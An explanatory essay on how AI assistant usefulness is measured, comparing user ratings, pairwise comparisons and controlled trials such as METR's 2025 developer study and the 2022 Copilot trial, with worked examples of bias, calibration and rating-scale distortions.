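# Pairwise comparisons and user ratings as measures of how useful AI assistants are

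## Usefulness, perceived usefulness and calibration

An AI assistant is useful to a person when the person's work goes better with it than it would without it. People who build or study assistants estimate this by asking users to rate the help, asking people to choose between two assistants side by side, or measuring what users achieve with and without one. The results often disagree, partly because the methods measure different things.

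Suppose a programmer spends 50 minutes repairing a fault with the help of a coding assistant, and an evaluator wants to know how much the assistant helped. If the programmer rates it four out of five, the evaluator learns that the programmer was fairly content, but can't convert the rating into minutes saved or assume that a colleague's four would mean the same. If the programmer instead sees repairs from two assistants and picks one, the evaluator learns which repair the programmer thought was better, but not whether either assistant was better than working alone. If similar faults take an average of 60 minutes to repair without the assistant, the evaluator can estimate that it saved ten minutes. That estimate is only as good as the match between the faults, and it doesn't show whether the code is any better or whether the programmer learned anything.

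An assistive agent is an AI system that helps a person with their own task. The term covers everything from code completion to an agent that works through many steps alone. The agent's measured benefit is the difference in the user's results (time, accuracy, learning, quality) with and without it, or between one assistant and another. For time, the benefit is the minutes a task would have taken unaided minus the minutes it took with help, so a negative number means the task took longer with help.

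Nobody can observe how long a task would have taken without the assistant, because a programmer cannot repair the same fault for the first time twice. Researchers can get round this by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without the assistant and using the average unaided time in place of the missing times, as Becker, Rush and colleagues did in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). A user who says "it saved me half an hour" is comparing the time the task took with an unaided time they have imagined.

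A direct rating is a judgement of one assistant or answer by itself, either on a scale or as an estimated amount of help. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes asks its users "How is Claude doing this session?", and Anthropic's *Data usage* describes the question as "a simple product satisfaction metric". This modest description is probably right, because satisfaction and estimated help can differ even within one questionnaire. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, analysed a survey at the bank BNY Mellon that asked engineers how satisfied they were with the assistant GitHub Copilot and how much time it saved them per week. About 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, yet around 60% reported saving less than an hour. Across the 2,754 people who answered both questions, the correlation was only 0.34. Nearly 400 were very satisfied but reported saving at most half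 an hour, and more than 100 reported saving over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. The hours are also the engineers' own estimates, so neither question measures the actual benefit.

A pairwise comparison is a choice between two assistants or outputs shown for the same task. Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's models, occasionally shows two responses to a prompt side by side and asks which one the user prefers. According to Google's *Feedback*, the choice helps the company understand "which model outputs users find most helpful". Each vote records the user's opinion of which output is more helpful, based on whatever criterion the user applies, such as accuracy, brevity or ease of checking. Evaluators can use a formula called the Bradley-Terry model to turn many votes into one score per assistant, but these scores only compare the assistants with one another. In *Stupid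 Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user complains of having to pick the better of two answers when both were wrong.

### Where "perceived usefulness" comes from

Perceived usefulness is how much a user believes an assistant helps, regardless of the measured benefit. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Fred Davis (1989) used the term for the degree to which a person believes that a system would improve their job performance. He distinguished it from perceived ease of use, the belief that the system would take little effort. Davis wanted to explain why people use some systems and not others. In both of his studies, perceived usefulness correlated with usage more strongly than perceived ease of use did. Ease of use correlated with current usage at 0.45 and with future usage at 0.59.

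The outcome in those correlations is use, not whether anyone's work improved. This was a reasonable choice for the problem being studied. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989) starts from the point that computer systems cannot improve an organisation's performance if nobody uses them, and that managers and professionals often resisted them. A later test, *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, replaced self-reported usage with actual usage of an email system. This measured adoption more reliably, but it still didn't measure whether people's work improved.

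A high score for perceived usefulness is decent evidence that people will adopt an assistant. Treating it as evidence of benefit also requires assuming that people can tell how much the assistant helps them.

### Calibration, bias and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between how much help users report and how much is measured. It is easily confused with bias and discrimination. Bias is the tendency of estimates to be too high or too low on average. Discrimination is the ability to rank things correctly, which for an evaluator mostly means that better assistants get higher ratings.

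A hypothetical example shows how usefulness, perceived usefulness and calibration differ. Ana and Ben each do the same five tasks with an assistant, then estimate how many minutes it saved them. Suppose we also know the true savings.

| Task | Measured saving (minutes) | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | −10 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | −10 | 10 | −20 |
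| 5 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 22 | 2 |

Ana's estimates are 20 minutes too high on every task, so her bias is +20. But she orders all ten pairs of the five tasks correctly, giving the higher estimate to the task with the larger saving. Ben's average estimate of 2 minutes is exactly right, so his bias is zero, but he orders only five of the ten pairs correctly, which is no better than chance. The C-statistic, which statisticians use to assess medical prediction models, is based on a similar count of pairs. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines it as the share of pairs, each with one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, in which the model predicted a higher risk for the patient who had it. A value of 0.5 means the model does no better than chance.

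The average size of the error is 20 minutes for both users, so it does not distinguish them. Ana misses by 20 minutes on each task, and Ben misses by 40, 0, 30, 10 and 20 minutes.

Whether Ana's or Ben's estimates are more useful depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A firm that wants the total saving can get it from Ben's estimates, while Ana's add up to eleven times the true figure. If the five rows were five assistants and the firm had to pick one, Ana's estimates would lead it to the best and Ben's to one that saves nothing. Ana's errors can also be corrected, because anyone who has measured her bias can subtract 20 from each estimate to get the true saving. No such correction exists for Ben's estimates. But Ana has no stopwatch and never believes that the assistant slowed her down, so she will presumably keep using it for tasks like the last two, where she lost half an hour in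 total.

Both patterns are plausible. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, notes that a statistical model may discriminate perfectly but give probabilities that are uniformly too high or too low, which is Ana's case. Something close to Ben's case can arise from a sensible strategy. *Metacognition about the past and future* points out that a person who has to predict his own success on each trial, in conditions that do not change, does best by stating his average success rate every time. His predictions will be right on average but won't show which trials he is about to fail. The same is true of a user who answers "a couple of minutes, I suppose" after every task.

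Different fields use these words differently, which causes some confusion. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* treats calibration and bias as complementary sides of one construct, so someone who correctly believes she got 75% of the items right counts as calibrated. Ben is perfectly calibrated by that standard. Researchers who work on prediction models call a match of averages "calibration-in-the-large" and ideally want agreement across the whole range of predictions as well. This wider sense suits assistants better, because reports of help that are right only on average are of little use to someone deciding when to use an assistant. Neither Ana nor Ben is well calibrated in this sense. In *How to measure metacognition*, a guide to measuring how well people judge their own performance, Fleming and Lau (2014) warn that researchers often conflate bias with discrimination (which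 they call sensitivity) when interpreting data, and that some common correlation measures mix the two.

### Scale error and judgement error

Ana and Ben reported minutes, but most users give ratings. A rating can be inaccurate because the user is wrong about how useful the assistant was, or because the rating doesn't accurately reflect what the user believes.

Suppose two programmers both believe, correctly, that an assistant saved them 20 minutes. One gives it five out of five, and the other, who rarely gives fives, gives it three. The difference is scale error, which comes from how people use the rating scale. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* quotes an old observation from psychology that people attach very different meanings to degrees of confidence, with some nearly always confident and others seldom. Fleming and Lau imagine a person who marks every answer "low confidence" out of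 shyness, despite being able to sense which answers are right. Similarly, a user who gives the top mark to every assistant that works at all may know which one is best, even though the ratings don't show it.

Judgement error is error in a person's belief about what helped. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants, who on average overestimated how much time and effort AI saved them on simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. Rewording the question, refining the scale or improving its labels would not correct this error, because people form the mistaken belief before they choose a rating.

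Pairwise comparison handles scale error fairly well, because a person who only has to choose between two options needs no private standard for a four. It can also cancel a judgement error that applies equally to both options, but an error that favours one of them will affect the vote. Ana overestimates the assistant's help by 20 minutes on every task, so she will always be right about which of two tasks it helped her with more. If she compares using the assistant on task 5 with doing the task alone, however, she will say it made no difference, when in fact she lost 20 minutes. Ben's choices will be wrong half the time in any format.

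Evidence suggests that such mistakes are common. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, showed people pairs of AI-written plans for answering a maths or trivia question. Users chose the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, then worked through one of the two, assigned at random, while the researchers recorded their accuracy and time. Users preferred the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They chose before using either plan, and people may judge better after finishing a task. Still, scale error cannot explain the result, because users chose between plans and did not rate them on a scale.

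An assistant may have an average rating of 4.6 because it helped its users, because they mistakenly believed it did, or because they rate generously. Ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

### When the user's opinion matters in itself

Perceived usefulness matters even when it is a poor measure of benefit, because people drop tools they dislike, and an assistant that saved time in a trial no longer does so once they stop using it. People also keep tools for reasons other than speed. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, 69% of the developers went on using the code editor Cursor, the main AI tool in the study, after it ended, although tasks had taken longer with AI allowed. One said that the work "felt like less effort". The researchers doubt that misjudged speed alone explains the continued use, and think that the developers were getting some real value from the tool.

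By the following year these opinions were strong enough to interfere with measurement. METR (2026), the research organisation behind that trial, reported that a growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Between 30% and 50% of developers in its newer study said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. This creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. METR attributed this mainly to developers expecting more speed from AI and to lower pay, though one developer who was torn about taking part said they really liked using AI.

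It is up to the user to judge whether some goals have been met. Research on technology acceptance eventually recognised this. IEEE's *Technology Acceptance Model* notes that a later descendant of Davis's model added habit and "hedonic motivation", roughly enjoyment, to the reasons why people use a system. Chen and colleagues' interviews with 11 of the bank's developers about productivity brought up frustration and a sense of owning one's work, as well as the rate of finished tasks. For someone who writes programs at the weekend for pleasure, the pleasure is the result, and timing her work cannot disprove her report of it. Scale error can still distort the rating she gives. And if she says that the assistant made the afternoon more fun than it would have been without one, she is estimating a counterfactual and can be wrong about it.

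## Why ratings on a scale hide differences between assistants

A user who rates an assistant on a scale has only a few marks to choose from, so the rating leaves out part of the user's opinion. Amazon's researchers saw this in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built "socialbots", chatbots that talk with users about films, sport or the news through Amazon's Alexa devices. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) describes five studies in which users rated conversations with three socialbots from 1 to 5. Users gave the same mark to more than one socialbot but had a clear order of preference among them.

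Anyone who rates six assistants on a five-point scale must give at least two of them the same rating. In practice, ties occur with fewer assistants because many people use only part of the scale.

Raters use different parts of the scale. A programmer, for example, might rarely give fives. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) borrows two terms for such habits from educational testing. Severity means giving lower marks than others do, and centrality means keeping to the middle of the scale. If the severe raters happen to get one of two equally good assistants, that assistant will look worse. Centrality shrinks the gap between the scores of a good assistant and a bad one.

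Ratings in the Alexa Prize varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5, slightly more than the 1.4 that would result if users gave all five marks equally often. Some of that variation reflects real differences between conversations, but the average also depended on who was rating. It was 3 for all users and 2.8 for those who had talked to the same socialbot at least twice. Amazon also recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users, who gave an average of 2.4, but they were answering the narrower question of how engaging the conversations were.

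### The Alexa Prize ratings against expert judgement

*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) examined how much a single rating reveals about a single conversation. It used 3,608 ten-turn conversations about films with Gunrock, the socialbot that won the 2018 competition. At the end of each conversation, the user had used a scale from one to five, called a Likert scale, to rate how likely they were to talk to the socialbot again.

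The top mark, a five, went to 44% of the conversations, while 18% got a four, 16% a three, 11% a two and 11% a one. Two conversations picked at random would therefore tie 28% of the time, mostly because both had a five.

Perhaps nearly half of the conversations really were excellent. An expert reviewed 50 randomly chosen conversations that users had given a five, and gave 27 of them a four or less. This may overstate how generous the users were, because the expert could only agree with a five or go below it, so even random differences between the expert and the users would have lowered the expert's ratings. The expert may also have been a strict grader.

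Comparing conversations in pairs avoids the problem of an expert who rates harshly. Two researchers, one of whom had spent more than a year on an Alexa Prize team, looked at about 400 pairs of conversations. For each pair, they chose the conversation after which they would be more likely to return if they were the user, or marked "cannot tell". They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Liang and colleagues dropped the pairs marked "cannot tell" and checked whether the experts had preferred the conversation with the higher user rating. The experts' preferences did not match the user ratings in about a third of the remaining pairs, and this share depended heavily on how far apart the two ratings were.

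| Gap between the two user ratings | Pairs where the experts preferred the lower-rated conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

Guessing at random would match the experts' preference 50% of the time, so a one-point gap in ratings is almost useless for predicting which conversation they would prefer. Even when one conversation was rated five and the other one, the experts preferred the lower-rated conversation about a sixth of the time. This is probably partly because some users rate more harshly than others, and the two ratings in a pair would mostly have come from different people.

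However, the experts did not take part in these conversations. Someone who was delighted that the socialbot could talk about their favourite film might want to talk to it again, even if the exchange looks clumsy to an outsider. Users know better than the experts whether they want to come back, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the user was wrong. The high kappa shows that the two experts had similar standards, but users may not share them.

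Liang and colleagues then trained a model to compare conversations, using the users' ratings after filtering out those that seemed misleading. Its choices matched the experts' on 89.2% of new pairs, so it is a good substitute for the experts, though not necessarily for the users.

All 3,608 conversations were with the same socialbot, so the test was to tell individual conversations apart. This is harder than telling two assistants apart, because an evaluator comparing assistants can average over thousands of conversations. Liang and colleagues accept that a statistical test on enough noisy ratings can show which of two chatbots is better.

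### How an average can favour the worse assistant

Averaging works if the errors in the ratings cancel out. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that some do not, and that averaged Likert ratings can even reverse a person's true preference between two systems. One version of their argument goes like this:

1. A mark stands for how much an output is worth to the rater, which economists call its utility.
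2. A rater prefers the system whose outputs are worth more to them on average.
3. A Likert scale only fixes the order of the marks. A 3 is better than a 2 and a 2 is better than a 1, but the steps between them need not be equally large in the rater's mind.
4. Averaging the marks treats all the steps as equal.
5. So if the steps are unequal, the system with the higher average mark may be the one whose outputs are worth less on average, and the rater will prefer the other.

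For example, suppose a programmer asks two assistants to fix bugs. A fix that fails is worth 0 to her, one that works but leaves untidy code is worth 0.9, and one that works and leaves tidy code is worth 1. She rates these outcomes 1, 2 and 3. Assistant A always fixes the bug but leaves untidy code. Assistant B fails 40% of the time and fixes the bug with tidy code the other 60%.

| | Fails (worth 0, mark 1) | Untidy (worth 0.9, mark 2) | Tidy (worth 1, mark 3) | Mean mark | Mean worth |
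|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Assistant B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

B has the higher average mark, but A is worth 50% more to her. The average is misleading because it counts the step from 1 to 2 the same as the step from 2 to 3, although the first is worth nine times as much to her. Z-scoring, a common statistical fix, subtracts each rater's average mark and divides by the spread of their marks. It wouldn't help here because the two steps would still count equally.

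Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that ratings can reverse the order of two assistants even when the steps on the scale are equal, because raters have to round. Suppose a rater always rounds up. An assistant whose outputs are all worth exactly 3 gets an average rating of 3. If half of another assistant's outputs are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1, they get 3s and 4s, so its average rating is 3.5 even though its outputs are worth only 2.6 on average. Rounding up adds less than a point to any output, so it can only reverse the order of assistants whose average worth differs by less than a point. Evaluators often compare assistants that close, such as a new version and the one it replaces.

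Assistant A would still lose if the programmer chose between individual repairs. If she saw one repair from each assistant, she would choose B's whenever it was tidy, which is 60% of the time. Her choices would show which repair was better but not by how much, so a failure by B would count no more than slight untidiness by A. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make the same objection to comparisons of single outputs. They propose instead showing people several outputs from each system and asking how likely it is, from 0 to 100%, that one system is better than the other.

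The researchers tested this with 90 crowdworkers, who read stories by human writers and by four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. They expected people to prefer each model to the next smaller one and the human writers to the smallest model, and to have no preference between the human writers and the largest model. Asking about whole systems produced all five expected results, while averaging ratings on a five-point scale produced only two.

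In the two comparisons between models where the ratings fell short, the larger model still had the higher average, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the remaining comparison, raters scored the largest GPT-3 above the human writers. The researchers counted this as a failure because earlier work had found that people could not tell the two apart, but people may still prefer one story to another when they can't tell which one a person wrote.

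How often reversals occur depends partly on how unequal the steps are. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a study of how people use scales in surveys, found that most respondents treat the steps as equal or depart from this only mildly. In the example, equal steps would make an untidy repair worth 0.5, but A is the better assistant only if such a repair is worth more than 0.6. If people rate assistants the way they answer surveys, unequal steps are therefore likely to cause reversals mainly when the assistants' ratings are close.

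### Who bothers to answer

Most users of a product never rate it. *Athena 2.0* (2021), which describes another Alexa Prize socialbot, reports that about 20% of users rated it. Many people had started the socialbot by accident and left after a turn or two, and some of them rated it anyway. The team removed these very short conversations from its analysis.

Ratings can be even rarer for agents that do longer work. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) studied OpenHands, an open-source coding agent whose chat window prompts users to give one to five stars each time the agent finishes a stretch of work. Users rated only about 5% of interactions. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions with 15,000 users, of which 1,747 sessions were rated, averaging 4.07 stars.

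A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer have had similar experiences to those who don't. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons don't meet this condition, because people click when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. They mention a deployed system whose feedback suggested a quality of 34%, although the true figure was 83%. Their source is their own earlier filing about the method, so the case is not strong evidence, but the figures are mathematically possible. If 83% of users are satisfied, 34% of the clicks will be thumbs-up when dissatisfied users are about nine and a half times as likely to click as satisfied ones.

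Their correction sorts conversations by topic, estimates the quality for each topic, and weights the estimates by how common the topics are among all conversations, including those without feedback. They tested it on simulated feedback, where they could set how much more often unhappy users responded. The plain share of thumbs-up differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, and the best version of the correction differed by 4 to 13. That version needed rough prior information about how common thumbs-up are and how much more common thumbs-down are. Versions without this information were still off by 22 to 33 points, because a bad assistant whose users all respond at the same rate can get the same feedback as a good one whose unhappy users respond more often.

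Evidence from OpenHands is more reassuring. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on 15 features, including the user's mood, the kind of task and the ways the agent failed. The only sizeable difference was that users sent more messages in the sessions they rated. The average rating of 4.07 also suggests that most people aren't responding just to complain. OpenHands asks for a rating after each stretch of work, which may draw in more contented users than a pair of easily ignored buttons.

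Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of the 78 who had never submitted feedback through the interface and gave a reason, about a third said they didn't know they could. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. The sample was not representative, but if frequent users respond more, their rating habits will strongly influence the average. In the Alexa Prize, people who returned to a socialbot gave lower ratings than users in general.

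Chen, Malhotra and colleagues also tried to fill in the missing ratings. They trained a model to predict how many stars a user would have given, then used the real ratings to correct for its errors. In one experiment they randomly assigned conversations to versions of the agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4. With 150 real ratings for each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about 4% in favour of the older model to 12% in favour of the newer one. Adding the predicted ratings narrowed this to 2–8% in favour of the newer one. The method can work with poor predictions (these had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings), but it assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Because the model predicts what users would have clicked, its predictions also reproduce any habit of giving five stars to everything that works.

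### Larger samples and better scales

Collecting more ratings is the simplest way to at least partly remedy many of these problems. Amazon connected each Alexa Prize user to a randomly chosen socialbot, so with enough users each socialbot got a similar mix of strict and generous raters. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, about 1,700 ratings per socialbot are enough to estimate the difference between two socialbots' averages to within 0.1, with 95% confidence.

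A larger sample doesn't correct errors that users share. If a million programmers used the scale the way the programmer in the example did, B would still win by 2.2 to 2.0. If users give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, collecting a million clicks will only give a more precise measure of the effect of flattery.

Raters also share a habit of giving top marks to anything acceptable, but changing the labels on the scale can weaken it. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, Garg and Johari (2018) analysed a 90-day randomised trial on an online marketplace for freelance work, in which more than 66,000 clients submitted feedback. Some clients rated freelancers from 0 to 5, and 80.6% of these ratings were fives. Because those ratings could go no higher, even an improvement worth a full point to every client could raise the average by only about 0.2. Other clients answered the same question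 by choosing one of six labels, from "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!", or compared the freelancer with their expectations or with others they had hired. On each of these verbal scales, at most 35.8% of answers were the top option.

The verbal answers also predicted behaviour better. Clients who called someone the best freelancer they had hired were 1.56 times as likely as the average client to hire that person again during the trial, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave a numerical five. This is partly because fewer freelancers received the top verbal answer, so they were a more select group. Clients were still generous when they used verbal labels. When they compared freelancers with others they had hired, they rated more than 80% as above average or better. Clients who gave many ratings also became more generous over time, by perhaps a full point after 100 ratings.

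Evaluators can also estimate how severe each rater is and adjust for it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a formula from educational testing called the many-facet Rasch model. For a rater choosing between a mark *k* and the mark just below it, the model assumes

log(probability of *k* / probability of *k* − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

Here each output has a quality, each criterion has a difficulty (accuracy may be harder to score well on than readability), and each rater has a severity. The threshold describes how reluctant that rater is to go from *k* − 1 to *k*, so the model can account for raters who avoid the ends of the scale. Fitting the model to all the ratings at once separates the quality of the outputs from the raters' habits.

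Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries, most of them written by AI models. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking of the summarising systems. This shows that rater habits can affect the result, but nobody knows the true ranking, so we can't tell whether the adjusted one is right.

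The adjustment also requires raters whose work overlaps, so that researchers can tell a harsh rater from a bad batch of summaries. Ratings inside a product rarely meet this condition. In the OpenHands study, only 12.75% of users who gave ratings did so in more than one session, and most of those rated just two sessions.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100, which avoids most of the rounding. They also suggest showing raters an example of the best possible output and one of the worst, so that the ends of the scale mean the same to everyone. Such examples are practical for translation, where a correct reference exists, but much harder to choose for stories or open-ended conversation, where outputs can be good in very different ways. They are probably easier to choose for an assistant that fixes software bugs than for one that gives career advice.

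Even without such repairs, ratings are useful because they can be much cheaper than comparisons. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues tested several methods on texts by four language models, with five participants for each method. They estimated that comparing the four models properly would take 32 participants and about €170 with direct ratings, but 299 participants and about €3,670 with pairwise comparisons. With groups this small, the estimates are rough. The pairwise version was also laborious, since each participant had to compare every possible pair of eight texts, and three of the five found this tedious or exhausting.

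Ratings also let a user reject both assistants. The ChatGPT user who complained about having to pick the better of two wrong answers could have given each one star.

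## Trials that set users' estimates against measured results

To show whether users know how much an assistant helps them, a study has to collect both their estimate and a measured result. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced programmers thought that AI had saved them about a fifth of their time, but it had slowed them down. In an older trial of GitHub Copilot, users appear to have underestimated how much time it saved them. Other studies have measured the security of users' code and their scores on a test.

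### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source software projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mainly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

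Setting the tasks in advance avoids a problem with some earlier field experiments, which counted lines of code or finished pieces of work. AI can raise both counts without saving time, because it may write wordier code or lead people to split a job into smaller parts.

The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They logged their own working time, including time spent revising code after a colleague had reviewed it, and usually recorded their screens. After the study, a survey asked how much AI had changed the time they needed, with 2 meaning twice as fast, 0.5 twice as slow and 1 no difference. This scale made it as easy to report a slowdown as a speedup, but each developer gave only one estimate for the whole study.

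Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a reduction of 20%. AI increased their measured time by 19%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, although the researchers paid them more for accurate predictions. The 34 economists predicted a reduction of 39%, and the 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

The figure of 19% comes from a regression:

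log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is the developer's prediction of how long the task would take without AI. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The equation includes the forecast to adjust for differences in task difficulty. By chance, the AI group had slightly harder tasks, which developers had forecast would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the rest. The raw average times differ by 34%, and the regression attributes part of this difference to the harder tasks.

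METR reports a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the increase in time. The true slowdown could have been very small, but a saving of 20% lies far outside the interval. In a post about how it had presented the trial, METR (2025) said it considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust takeaway than the slowdown and had thought about leading with that finding. It put the slowdown in the title of its main graph instead because it was confident in the measurement.

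The developers' forecasts were still informative. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they couldn't. On the tasks for which they predicted the largest savings, 33% or more, AI did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank. Like Ana's estimates in the earlier example, their predicted savings were too high but roughly in the right order, though the trial was too small for firm conclusions about groups of tasks. The developers gave only one estimate after the work, so nobody knows whether they could have identified afterwards the tasks on which AI had slowed them down.

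### Objections to the METR trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample. The usual confidence interval allows for chance variation between tasks but not between developers. When Becker and colleagues allowed for both, the interval became somewhat wider. They estimate that 75% of the developers were slower with AI, so one or two extreme cases are unlikely to explain the average. The group may still have been unusual, because programmers who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to take part.

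Another objection is that the developers were not skilled enough with the tools. Although 93% had used chatbots or similar tools before, only 44% had used Cursor. However, AI slowed down those who had used Cursor about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer initially recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience was roughly 25% faster with AI. A second developer, whom AI had slowed down, later told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. Including this developer's tasks moves the estimated effect for experienced users to about zero, but two people are too few to show whether more practice helps.

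The developers also knew they were in an experiment about AI. Several said this sometimes led them to use it when it was unproductive, and the comparison with developers who reported using AI as they normally would was inconclusive. Developers may also have done more work per task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, although this could be chance (p = 0.16) and longer code does not necessarily do more. Developers who said their tasks had grown had a smaller slowdown than the others, which suggests that extra work does not explain the slowdown.

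The developers logged the measured times themselves, but reporting the hours spent on a finished task is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken without AI. Where the researchers could check the logs against screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the logs and 25% based on the recordings.

The type of project limits how widely the result applies. The developers knew their code very well, and the slowdown was larger on familiar kinds of task. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

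The slowdown was measured with the AI tools of February to June 2025 and is not an estimate of how AI affects programmers now. By February 2026, METR thought developers were probably gaining more speed from AI than a year earlier, although selection effects in its later trial made the size of the change unclear. The 2025 trial also can't show whether people misjudge newer agents as badly.

### The Copilot trial, in which users guessed too low

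*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial from May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available. The researchers came from Microsoft, MIT and GitHub, which makes Copilot. They hired 95 professional programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked each to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Pay ranged from $20 for those who took more than two and a half hours to $160 for those who finished within 30 minutes.

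The researchers randomly gave 45 of the programmers access to Copilot and a one-minute video about it. The other 50 worked without Copilot but could search the web as usual. The researchers timed each programmer from receiving the starter code until their program first passed all 12 of the researchers' tests. In each group, 35 people completed both the task and the final survey. Copilot users took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took. On average, Copilot users estimated that it had raised their productivity by 35%.

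These percentages may not be comparable. The measured figure is a reduction in time, but the question was about productivity. A 35% rise in productivity cuts the time a task takes by only 26%, while going from 161 minutes to 71 is a 126% rise. If the programmers answered the question literally, they underestimated Copilot by more than the published figures suggest, and they guessed too low even if they meant that they had saved 35% of the time.

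The evidence that users underestimated Copilot's effect is weaker than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%, which includes the users' estimate of 35%, so they may have been right about the average effect. The Copilot figures also leave out people who didn't finish, and there were more of them in the group without Copilot. In METR's trial, chance could not plausibly explain the whole gap between the estimated and measured effects.

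The answers from the control group, who had not used Copilot, are more informative. After these programmers finished, the researchers showed them a one-minute demonstration and asked how much faster Copilot would have made them. Their average answer was also 35%. Using Copilot for a whole task thus made no difference to the average estimate, which suggests that people mostly reported what they expected of such a tool. Similarly, the estimate METR's developers gave after many hours of work with AI (20%) was close to their original forecast (24%).

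Experience with Copilot did affect the answers to another question, which asked for the highest monthly price at which people would want to hear about the product's release. Copilot users named $27.25 on average, and the control group named $16.91. Trying the assistant seems to have made people value it more without making them think it saved more time.

Lobentanzer (2026) reviews several such trials in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* and attributes the difference between the two results to the complexity of the tasks. Writing a small web server is a well-defined exercise that needs no knowledge of an existing project, so an assistant can do much of it. This explanation is plausible, but the trials also differed in the tools, the programmers' experience and how they were paid, so complexity may be only part of the reason.

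It also explains the measured times better than it explains the estimates. Users in one trial estimated a 20% gain but took 19% more time with the assistant, while users in the other estimated a 35% gain and took 56% less time. If people tend to guess a moderate gain regardless of the actual effect, they will overestimate poor assistants and underestimate very good ones. Two trials are not enough to establish this, but they do show that users don't always overestimate the assistant.

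### Security and test scores

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) examined code security, which is harder for users to notice than speed. Participants solved security-related programming tasks with or without an AI assistant. The five tasks covered Python, JavaScript and C, according to a later study, *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). People with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

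A firm that had only asked these programmers whether their code was secure would have concluded that the assistant made the code safer. This mistake is more serious than misjudging time saved, because programmers who believe their code is secure have less reason to check it.

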